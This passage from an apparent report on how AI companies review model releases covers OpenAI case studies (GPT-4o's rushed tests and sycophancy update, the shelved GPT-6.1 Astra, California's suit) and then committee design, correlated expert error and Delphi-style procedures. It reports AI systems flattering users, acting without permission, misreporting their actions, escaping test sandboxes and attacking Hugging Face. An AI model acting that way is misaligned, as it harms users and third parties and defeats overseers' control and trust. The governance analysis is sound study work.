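It is harder to establish what OpenAI's own directors heard. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, describes a board meeting that winter. Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Nobody from management mentioned India during the six-hour meeting, but an employee told an independent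 director about it in the hallway afterwards. Hagey also reports that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the joint safety board's review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he said he had given no such advice.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had given directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. She and three colleagues had dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days, so her account comes from the losing side of a bitter dispute. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by citing an outside law firm's review, which found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. That finding is about the directors' motives and doesn't contradict what Toner said about the joint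 safety board. The safety board's written approvals from 2022 would settle the point better than either side's recollection.

Microsoft launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023. In long conversations the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and within two weeks Microsoft limited each chat to five exchanges. An earlier review might have caught the problem, since users in trials in India had already run into odd behaviour. But the board approved those trials once it looked at them, so reviewing them earlier might have changed nothing. A better discussion procedure would not have helped, because the reviewers did not know there was anything to discuss.

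### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, five months after adopting the first version of its Preparedness Framework and the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. That July, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, by Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski of the Washington Post, reported that staff had squeezed the framework's tests into a single week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the testing began. One employee told the Post anonymously, "We basically failed at the process."

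A second newspaper investigation gave a similar account with slightly different numbers. Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal wrote in September 2024 that safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Her sources said that executives wanted to get ahead of Google, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed.

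The employees objected more to the process than to the model, which many of them expected to pass. They argued that the tests could hardly have changed a decision the company had already announced to its own staff. This objection is awkward to raise with a review body, because the body decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a lack of time for proper testing doesn't settle that either way. If the rules had required reviewers to confirm that they had enough time, the complaint would at least have had a place on the agenda.

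OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the team had not skimped on the tests, but that the company did not want to repeat the experience. The system card, the safety report OpenAI published that August, supports part of this defence. More than 100 outside testers worked with successive versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June. The card rates the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other categories the framework covered, and the framework permitted the release of a medium-risk model. The later analysis that worried Seetharaman's sources may have led to the medium rating, in which case the release broke no rule. The two sides can both be right about the facts, because outsiders had months to attack the model but the company's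 staff had about a week for the formal tests of catastrophic risk.

Seven complaints filed in California in November 2025 allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o and limited its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). They blame ChatGPT for several suicides and psychological injuries. In 2026, Florida's attorney general alleged that Altman personally overruled safety staff so that GPT-4o's launch would come before Google's, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A private plaintiff makes a similar allegation in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which names both OpenAI and Altman as defendants and repeats the employee's remark about the party.

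A dozen complaints that quote the same anonymous employee provide only one witness, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. If a plaintiff proved the allegation about Altman, that would be new, but it would not show that he broke the company's rules, which already gave the chief executive the final decision. A court would want to know what his staff had told him before he decided.

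The harms in these suits also differ from those the hurried tests covered. The framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own, but not what happens when a lonely or suicidal person talks to a chatbot for months. Another three weeks of the same tests might have produced better figures on persuasion and still missed the problem the plaintiffs are suing over.

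### Testers who thought the update felt off

The third case has the best evidence, because OpenAI described its own mistake. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. After seeing this behavior, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28. It published a full account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

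The fault came from the last stage of training, in which an automated system scores the model's answers and training makes highly scored kinds of answer more common. OpenAI had added a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the new score made the model more likely to agree with users and weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. The same update included several other changes, such as better use of the model's memory of past chats. Each had looked beneficial when staff examined it alone.

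Before the launch, OpenAI's standard automated evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users received the new version while others kept the old one. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, so it could not quantify their concern. The company chose the favourable data over the testers' impressions and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

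According to OpenAI, no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the testers were more concerned with tone and style. Employees later told Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times, for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), that the team responsible for the model's manner had found the update too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. The A/B tests had shown that users were more likely to come back to it each day. If the employees remember correctly, the testers had described the problem quite well without using the company's word for it. But the employees were speaking after the scandal, and may have remembered a vague unease as a precise warning.

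Neither account shows how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If testers object to half of all launches, their unease is a weak signal and OpenAI's decision to launch was reasonable on what it knew, but if they object to only one in twenty, it should have stopped. A company can learn how much weight to give testers' unease only by recording their impressions before every launch and checking them against what happens later, which OpenAI did not report doing.

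The two kinds of evidence were also less independent than they seemed. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the A/B tests in effect measured whether users were pleased. A good result was therefore almost guaranteed, and it could not show whether the model pleased people in a harmful way. Only the testers judged the model by another standard, yet the company treated their view as the weaker evidence.

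OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability, hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) and personality problems as reasons to block one. It also planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and began work on evaluations for sycophancy. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. This matters most for a tester with doubts, whose objection now counts even without quantitative evidence. The commitment does not specify who decides whether an impression is strong enough, and the post-mortem does not name the person or committee that made the original choice.

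### Two stops in 2026

In August 2026, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also put a two-week pause on the reinforcement-learning training it was using to prepare its latest models for deployment. It reports in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. The doubts affected the timing and conditions of the release, but GPT-6 Astra still came out in September, with stronger safeguards.

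The decision on the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, is closer to a plain refusal. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model had failed to meet its standards in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "model laziness", a tendency to give up on hard tasks, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its own actions. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive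 Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify them.

News coverage sometimes confuses this decision with a training incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said, according to Mint, that the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident led to a pause in training and other work with the most capable models, but it was not the reason OpenAI gave for shelving the release.

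Scrapping Astra 6.1 carried commercial risks for OpenAI. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) points out that the decision came a day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also considers the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its technology is, and replies that investors had been reacting badly to safety worries. That makes a publicity stunt less likely, though it doesn't prove anything about motives. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on the market and is keeping the shelved model's base for future versions. Holding back an upgrade does less commercial harm than withdrawing a flagship, so this decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if stopping a release left it with nothing to sell.

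The case also shows the danger of judging a model only against its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra looked bad partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra. But on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If GPT-6.1 Astra had only matched GPT-6 Astra on deception and scope, the comparison would have favoured release. Jain's reference to a "bar" suggests that OpenAI also applies a fixed standard, but she did not say what that standard is.

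It is unclear what the Safety Advisory Group did in either case. The framework calls for its recommendation before a release, but the reports by Reuters, Mint, The Free Press Journal and Jackson mention neither the group nor a vote. The safety team may have raised concerns and persuaded everyone, or the group may have split and the chief executive sided with the cautious members. Executives could also have decided before the group met. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, and each would offer a different lesson about how to design a review body.

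### California's complaint

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case concerns how the company tested its models, not whether it should have released one, but it is included here because the state makes claims about the company's internal oversight. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight", after assuring the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored such tests. In the weeks before the attack, the state says, the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI allegedly learned that it had lost control only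 when Hugging Face told it days later. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta as blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety".

The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. OpenAI may have overruled staff who saw the signs, or nobody may have seen them, which would be a monitoring problem that protecting dissenters would not fix. The introduction to the complaint does not specify which happened or identify any reviewer whose objection the company rejected. The claim about culture is broader still, since a court can find that a company was careless without learning what was said in its meetings.

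OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI developer has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said that since July OpenAI had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Pusateri said OpenAI had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

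The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that discovery, when each side must hand over documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the parties not settling first.

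### The cases by mechanism

| Case | How the doubt failed or succeeded | Best-supported fact | Still in dispute or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft bypassed the review body | Microsoft admitted testing without prior review | What Altman told OpenAI's directors |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Leaders fixed the date before the tests | Two newspapers reported about a week of formal testing | Whether Altman overruled safety staff |
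| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Favourable data outweighed testers' impressions | OpenAI admitted it and withdrew the update | How specific the testers' warnings were |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Doubts delayed the first and stopped the second | OpenAI confirmed the pauses and the shelved release | What the Safety Advisory Group advised |
| California's suit, November 2026 | None established; the state alleges ignored or missed signs during testing | OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control | Whether any reviewer objected |

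Only the 2025 update closely resembles the psychologists' experiments, because the group had both kinds of evidence and gave one too little weight. The other two failures had little to do with how the reviewers discussed the evidence. One body never got to discuss the test, and the staff who examined GPT-4o were working towards a date that others had already chosen. Someone who designs a review body from the laboratory research alone could easily overlook both problems.

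These cases cannot show how often objections fail to change a release decision. They come from one company, and most became public through a leak, a quarrel or a scandal. Suppose a review body hears a hundred serious objections in a year, acts on ninety and wrongly dismisses ten. If two of the ten leak and none of the ninety does, the public record will suggest that the body always ignores objections. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became news because OpenAI had planned to launch it the following month, but the press rarely covers a tester who gets a model fixed. Hindsight distorts the record further, since reporters look for the person who warned of a disaster that happened and have no reason to look for the many who warned of one that didn't. Estimating how well review bodies listen would require a full list of objections, including those that turned out to be wrong, and no AI company has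 published one.

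## Choosing the members and the chair

Whoever chooses the members of a release review body determines much of its advice before it meets. Members bring their knowledge, financial interests and loyalties, and good procedure can only partly make up for a poor selection. There is little direct evidence from AI companies, so most of the guidance comes from AI ethics boards, drug advisory committees and the statistics of combining expert opinions.

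### Size, and why headcount misleads

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists boards ranging from 8 members, on Google's short-lived external AI council, to 22, on Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about online content. A large board can handle more cases in more depth and include people from more backgrounds. Members of a small board can discuss and agree more easily, but one member's conflict of interest does more damage. The paper suggests that a board's size should grow with its workload.

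The number of members is a poor measure of how much independent judgement a body contains. Suppose seven reviewers each estimate the probability that a model will cause severe harm, and the chair averages their answers. Averaging helps because one reviewer's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it does not remove errors they share. If all seven relied on a test that the model had recognised as a test, all seven estimates, and therefore their average, may be too low.

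Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this matters. Let σ² be the variance of each reviewer's error, and let r be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

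m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For seven reviewers with r = 0.5, m is 7/4, or 1.75. With r = 0.1, it is 7/1.6, or about 4.4.

| Number of reviewers | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

A group of reviewers whose errors have a correlation of r is never worth more than 1/r independent reviewers, however large the group. Three reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth more than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called it surprising that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, though they note that agreement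 between judges varies greatly between fields. A company can estimate r for its own reviewers only if it records their forecasts and later compares them with what happened.

Common working arrangements raise r. Colleagues from one team have learned to look for the same failures, people who read the same evaluations are misled by the same flaws, and people who report to the same manager have the same reason to please that manager. Recruiting an eighth member from elsewhere can therefore help more than recruiting ten from the same team. If the new member's errors are unrelated to those of seven reviewers with r = 0.5, the group's worth rises from 1.75 independent reviewers to 2.75, provided the chair gives the new member's estimate a weight of about 36%. If the chair simply averages all eight estimates, it rises only to 2.2. Giving every member an equal vote has a similar drawback, since seven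 people who share a mistake can outvote the one who doesn't.

The formula applies to estimates, such as the chance that attackers will get past a safeguard, but not to disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. It assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate.

### Expertise and background

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect most ethics boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. A body that reviews a frontier model also needs people, such as a biologist and a security specialist, who understand the particular dangers, and someone who knows how the monitoring works in practice. How senior the members should be is harder to decide. Executives take senior members more seriously and tell them more, which matters for a body that can only advise. But junior staff often do the work and know where a test went wrong. The body can keep senior members and still invite the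 person who ran each test to present it.

Research on teams supports mixing specialities more clearly than it supports diversity in general. In 2007 Sujin Horwitz and Irwin Horwitz combined 35 studies of teams and found that differences in expertise and education were associated with slightly better performance, with a correlation of about 0.1. Differences in age, sex and ethnicity had no overall relationship with it. A correlation of 0.1 explains only about 1% of the variation in performance between teams, so the main reason to seek a mix of expertise is that the body needs particular knowledge.

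Samuel Sommers's 2006 experiment with mock juries was more encouraging about demographic diversity. Racially mixed juries of six deliberated for about 50 minutes, compared with 38 for all-white juries. The mixed juries also discussed more case facts (about 30, compared with 26) and made fewer factual errors (about 4, compared with 7). Their white members accounted for much of the improvement, which suggests that people prepare and argue more carefully when they don't expect everyone to share their view. The trial concerned a Black defendant, so race may have mattered more than it would in a discussion of cyberattacks.

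### Appointment, removal and terms

An executive who appoints the reviewers can choose people who understand the product and whose advice he or she will take seriously. The executive can also fill the body with people who rarely object, without asking anyone to keep quiet. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier prefer a special formation committee for the first appointments, because a bad start can make the whole board fail. Google's council failed partly because two of its first members were so controversial that employees petitioned for their removal. After the first appointments, they write, a board is more independent if it appoints its own new members. The drawback is that members may choose people who think as they do, which raises r again.

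They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of a member's decision on the substance of a case. This protects an outsider better than an employee, whom the company can move to another job. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of preparedness to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, two months after it set up a board-level safety committee that included him. The account doesn't show that his views on safety were the reason, but a reviewer who sees a colleague moved this way may wonder whether they were.

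OpenAI justifies the renewable one-year terms on its Safety Advisory Group as a balance between continuity and fresh perspectives. New members may well notice a risk that their predecessors had come to treat as normal. However, members who want another year depend on the goodwill of the chief executive, whose plans they review. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew twice, which gives them longer to make unpopular decisions, though expertise in AI can go out of date within three years. A fixed two-year term, renewable by the board of directors, would keep most of the benefit of turnover, and members would no longer depend on the chief executive for renewal.

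### Equity, bonuses and fees

Almost every employee of an AI company has some financial interest in its success, so a rule that excluded shareholders would exclude most of the people who know the models. Shareholders are likely to gain soon after a launch. They would also lose money if the release ended in catastrophe, but that is unlikely, and most of the loss may fall on other people.

Drug regulation offers the best evidence on how such interests affect votes. The US Food and Drug Administration asks panels of outside experts whether to approve new drugs, and the experts disclose their ties to companies. In 2006 Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but only about 1% of members recused themselves. When the researchers removed the votes of conflicted members, support for the drug usually fell,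 but the outcome of the vote never changed.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's larger study, published in 2014, covered votes from 1997 to 2011 and distinguished between types of financial tie. Members voted in the sponsor's favour about 52% of the time on average. Those with financial ties only to the sponsor did so about 63% of the time, and those who had sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone did so about 84% of the time. Members with ties to several competing firms showed no such tendency. Neither study can prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may seek out experts who already like their products.

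An employee with shares in one AI company is like the experts tied to a single sponsor, but the employee's salary and career also depend on the company, so the findings probably understate the problem inside a company. They also suggest that an outside expert who advises several AI companies may be a safer choice than one who advises only the company under review.

A bonus for launching on time is worse than equity because it directly rewards approval, and a company can exclude reviewers from the bonus without losing their expertise. It can also make sure that nobody responsible for the product decides reviewers' pay or promotion. Outside members need to be paid if they are to do serious work. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly receive six-figure sums. A large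 fee lets members spend more time on the work but also gives them something to lose, so the company should fix the amount for the whole term.

### Insiders and outsiders

Employees know which test results their colleagues trust, which safeguards often break and whom to ask. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier see easier access to information as the main advantage of an internal board. But management can disband the board, the board needs good relations to get anything done, and its members have little protection if they recommend something unwelcome.

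Outsiders have less to lose by putting the public interest first, and they can resign in public. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's board did so after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. The resignations drew attention to the plan but left the board with two critics instead of eleven. Outsiders may also lack the time and information to find problems. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic complains that none of OpenAI's new outside assessors can read the company's internal messages.

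The formula helps to weigh knowledge against independence. If outsiders, knowing less, make errors with twice the variance of insiders' errors, one outsider is worth half an insider. But if the correlation between members' errors is 0.5 among insiders and 0.1 among outsiders, seven outsiders are worth about 2.2 independent insiders, while seven insiders are worth only 1.75. Four insiders and three outsiders are worth 2.85, as long as the two groups' errors are unrelated and the chair weights their estimates properly. These numbers are invented, and it is optimistic to assume that the groups' errors are unrelated, since both may read the same papers. But a mixed body does better than one made up of only insiders or only outsiders over a wide range of plausible values, which is a good reason to put a few outsiders on the body itself instead of asking them for comments afterwards.

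### The chair

The chair sets the agenda, decides who speaks and determines what the written recommendation contains. An executive chair can get documents quickly and command attention, but members may defer to rank, as the experiments on powerful leaders suggest. This risk is greatest when the chair also makes the final decision. A chair from the product side has a conflict of interest, because an adverse recommendation would delay their own work.

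A chair from the safety side can also have too many roles. In April 2025 a spokesperson for OpenAI told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who then chaired the Safety Advisory Group, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. Such a chair knows the material better than anyone else, but members who find a safeguard inadequate may be criticising the chair's own decision. OpenAI expects the role to rotate, which limits any one person's influence. The 2025 framework does not name the group's members, so outsiders cannot check how many come from product teams or how often the chair changes.

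### The boards above the reviewers

OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee has become formally more independent since 2024. OpenAI (2024) set it up that May under Bret Taylor, who also chaired the whole board. The other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, who was therefore on a committee meant to oversee his own decisions. Five senior employees also sat on it, including Mądry and the chief scientist. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The company declined to tell Obsolete why Altman had left.

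OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 created a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it on several conditions. When deciding on safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board without a vote, while all the other directors at the time sat on both. A second director had to move to the same arrangement within a year.

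Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, assessed these conditions in early September. It found that the committee had used its powers, citing Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the committee had met no pushback. But the campaign also found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose appointments to both boards the OpenAI Foundation announced in July, lead financial companies that buy from OpenAI.

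Some of these ties matter more than others. A bank that depends on OpenAI's models would suffer if one of them caused a disaster, so its chief executive has reason to want caution as well as speed. The agreements let the company's board decide whether a tie compromises a director's independence, so the directors judge one another. The campaign's more serious complaint may be about staff. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public sign that anyone works for it full time, though the company must supply the Foundation with the people and resources it needs. The agreement on those resources is not public, so OpenAI may provide help that outsiders cannot see.

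A few days later OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, with only an observer's seat at the company. This matches the terms for the second director, although the announcement did not explicitly say that he filled that place. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government, so he knows the company from the inside but has some distance from it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A committee appointed to please management would probably not have included him. But one outspoken member cannot make up for a lack of staff, especially when he still holds a government post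 in which he must recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Anthropic went further in separating its overseers from its profits. When it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it gave the trustees one-year terms, no financial stake in the company and the power to choose their successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can still change the trust without the trustees' consent. Experts without other commitments also proved hard to find. Two of the first five trustees left within about seven months. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, wanted to avoid conflicts with its policy work, and Christiano left for the US AI Safety Institute. Trustees without shares have less reason than OpenAI's directors to favour a launch, but they normally learn of the decision only afterwards.

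### Who prepares the evidence

A committee can judge only the information it receives, so the people who write its papers may influence the outcome more than its members do. At OpenAI, the preparedness team did much of this work, assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity.

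OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW pointed out that nobody disputed this division of the work. OpenAI described the change as streamlining, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The change was also less sudden than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work.

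There is a reasonable case for the change. People who work beside the engineers see problems earlier and can get them fixed, while a central risk team may write warnings that nobody acts on. The danger is a hidden profile, in which the facts that reveal a risk are split across separate reports. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model with strong hacking skills that can also work alone for long periods could get around the company's monitoring and weaken the company's control over every other risk. Separate reports on cybersecurity and autonomy might each look tolerable, and the review body would have to combine them itself to see the danger.

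One person, Jain, can still see all the reports. But if she misjudges something, the error may appear in every paper the committee receives, which would raise r however varied the members are. The new arrangement has not stopped OpenAI from acting cautiously, since the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reported change. Without a record of what the specialists submitted, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence has become better or worse.

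A review body can protect itself by employing an analyst who answers to the chair, has access to the original test results and can ask any tester to attend. It can also commission outside opinions on the evidence. OpenAI's framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to do this but does not require it, so a member who asks for a second opinion may seem to distrust colleagues. If the rules required one for every model above a certain threshold, the request would not suggest distrust.

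Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes another option for boards of directors, a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It would look for risk practices that do not work and give directors a more accurate idea of the current risk. This could partly remedy the lack of staff that critics see at OpenAI's committee. Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can spot a bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that audit quality depends on access to technical information, and that companies have to balance the auditors' independence against the security of company secrets. An annual audit will not find a test result that went missing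 the week before a launch, so the review body still needs its own analyst.

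## Collecting judgements before the discussion

Even a well-chosen review body can lose much of its independence early in a meeting, because members tend to agree with the first confident speaker. They can avoid this by writing down their judgements before they hear one another's. The best-known example is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. A release review body can adapt this method and still hold an ordinary meeting.

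### The procedure

1. An analyst who has no vote sends every member the same evidence file and the exact question to answer. Anyone who knows a relevant fact that is missing tells the analyst, who adds it to everybody's file.
2. Each member works alone and writes down a probability and the main reason for it.
3. The analyst shows all the answers together, without names, and puts the reasons ahead of the numbers.
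4. The meeting starts with the question on which the estimates differ most, and with the reasons behind the highest and lowest.
5. The chair runs the discussion but gives an opinion only after everyone else has spoken. The same rule applies to the final decider, if he or she attends.
6. Members judge again, alone and in writing, and note what changed their minds. The analyst keeps both rounds.

The first step reduces the risk of a hidden profile, but only for facts that somebody recognises as relevant. Anonymity is hard to maintain in a small group, since a remark about virus cultures probably comes from the only virologist. Anonymity still helps, because members can read the chair's estimate without knowing whose it is.

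### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether a model crosses a biological threshold by giving novices real help in making a known threat. So that everyone answers the same question, the analyst defines "real help" to mean that novices with the model would complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure at least twice as often as novices with only the tools of 2021. The file includes a trial with 40 novices, half of whom had the model. The trial's summary reports no clear difference between the groups. The details and numbers in this example are invented.

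| Member | First estimate | Main reason | Second estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | Novices fail at the laboratory bench, whatever they read | 10% | The trial is weaker evidence than it seemed |
| B | 8% | No clear difference in the trial | 35% | G's finding |
| C | 10% | No clear difference in the trial | 40% | G's finding |
| D | 10% | Outside biologists found errors in the model's instructions | 40% | The biologists had not tested it with search |
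| E | 12% | No clear difference in the trial | 45% | G's finding |
| F | 15% | The trial, though written test scores rose | 50% | G's finding |
| G | 80% | Session logs show that the model's search tool failed for half the group, and the other half did very well | 60% | Those with a working tool had easier tasks |

The first estimates average 20%, which is not close to what anyone with a strong view believes. The average would have been the same if all seven members had written 20%, but they would have had little to discuss. G's warning is even less visible in the median, 10%, and a simple vote would have gone six to one against finding the threshold crossed. If the company treated a threshold as crossed whenever the average reached 25%, it would have cleared the model after the first round but not after the second, when the average was 40%.

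Later estimates are not always better, but the second round is more informative here because G had found a fault in the main evidence, on which four of the six low estimates depended. G also learned something and gave a lower estimate. The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with a working search tool, which nobody would have proposed after seeing only an average of 20%. Member A still thinks that a lack of practical skill stops novices, and another round of estimates probably won't settle that. The final decider should see this disagreement as it stands; the section on deciding and recording objections covers how much weight to give it.

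### Voting in turn and voting at once

The best real-world evidence on independent judgements comes from the FDA's advisory committees. Until the summer of 2007, their members voted aloud, one after another. When a chair opened the vote on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the first member he called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." To stop early votes from influencing later ones, the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, at first by show of hands and later with electronic buttons. Members explain their votes afterwards.

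Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from voting in turn to voting simultaneously as a natural experiment. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 yes-or-no questions from 1996 to 2014. Members voted in turn on 375 of the questions and simultaneously on 438. The vote was unanimous on 48% of the questions when members voted in turn, compared with 29% when they voted simultaneously. Members voting in turn were also about six percentage points more likely to agree with the person just before them.

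Members may agree because the evidence is clear, so these figures alone do not prove that anyone copied. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model with two types of member: one uses only their own reading of the evidence, and the other also learns from earlier votes. Each member votes yes if the probability that yes is correct exceeds a cut-off, which the researchers estimated at 58%. Suppose a member of the second type starts undecided, and her own evidence puts the probability at 40%. She would vote no. But the earlier votes, taken alone, would put it at 80%. Multiplying the odds gives

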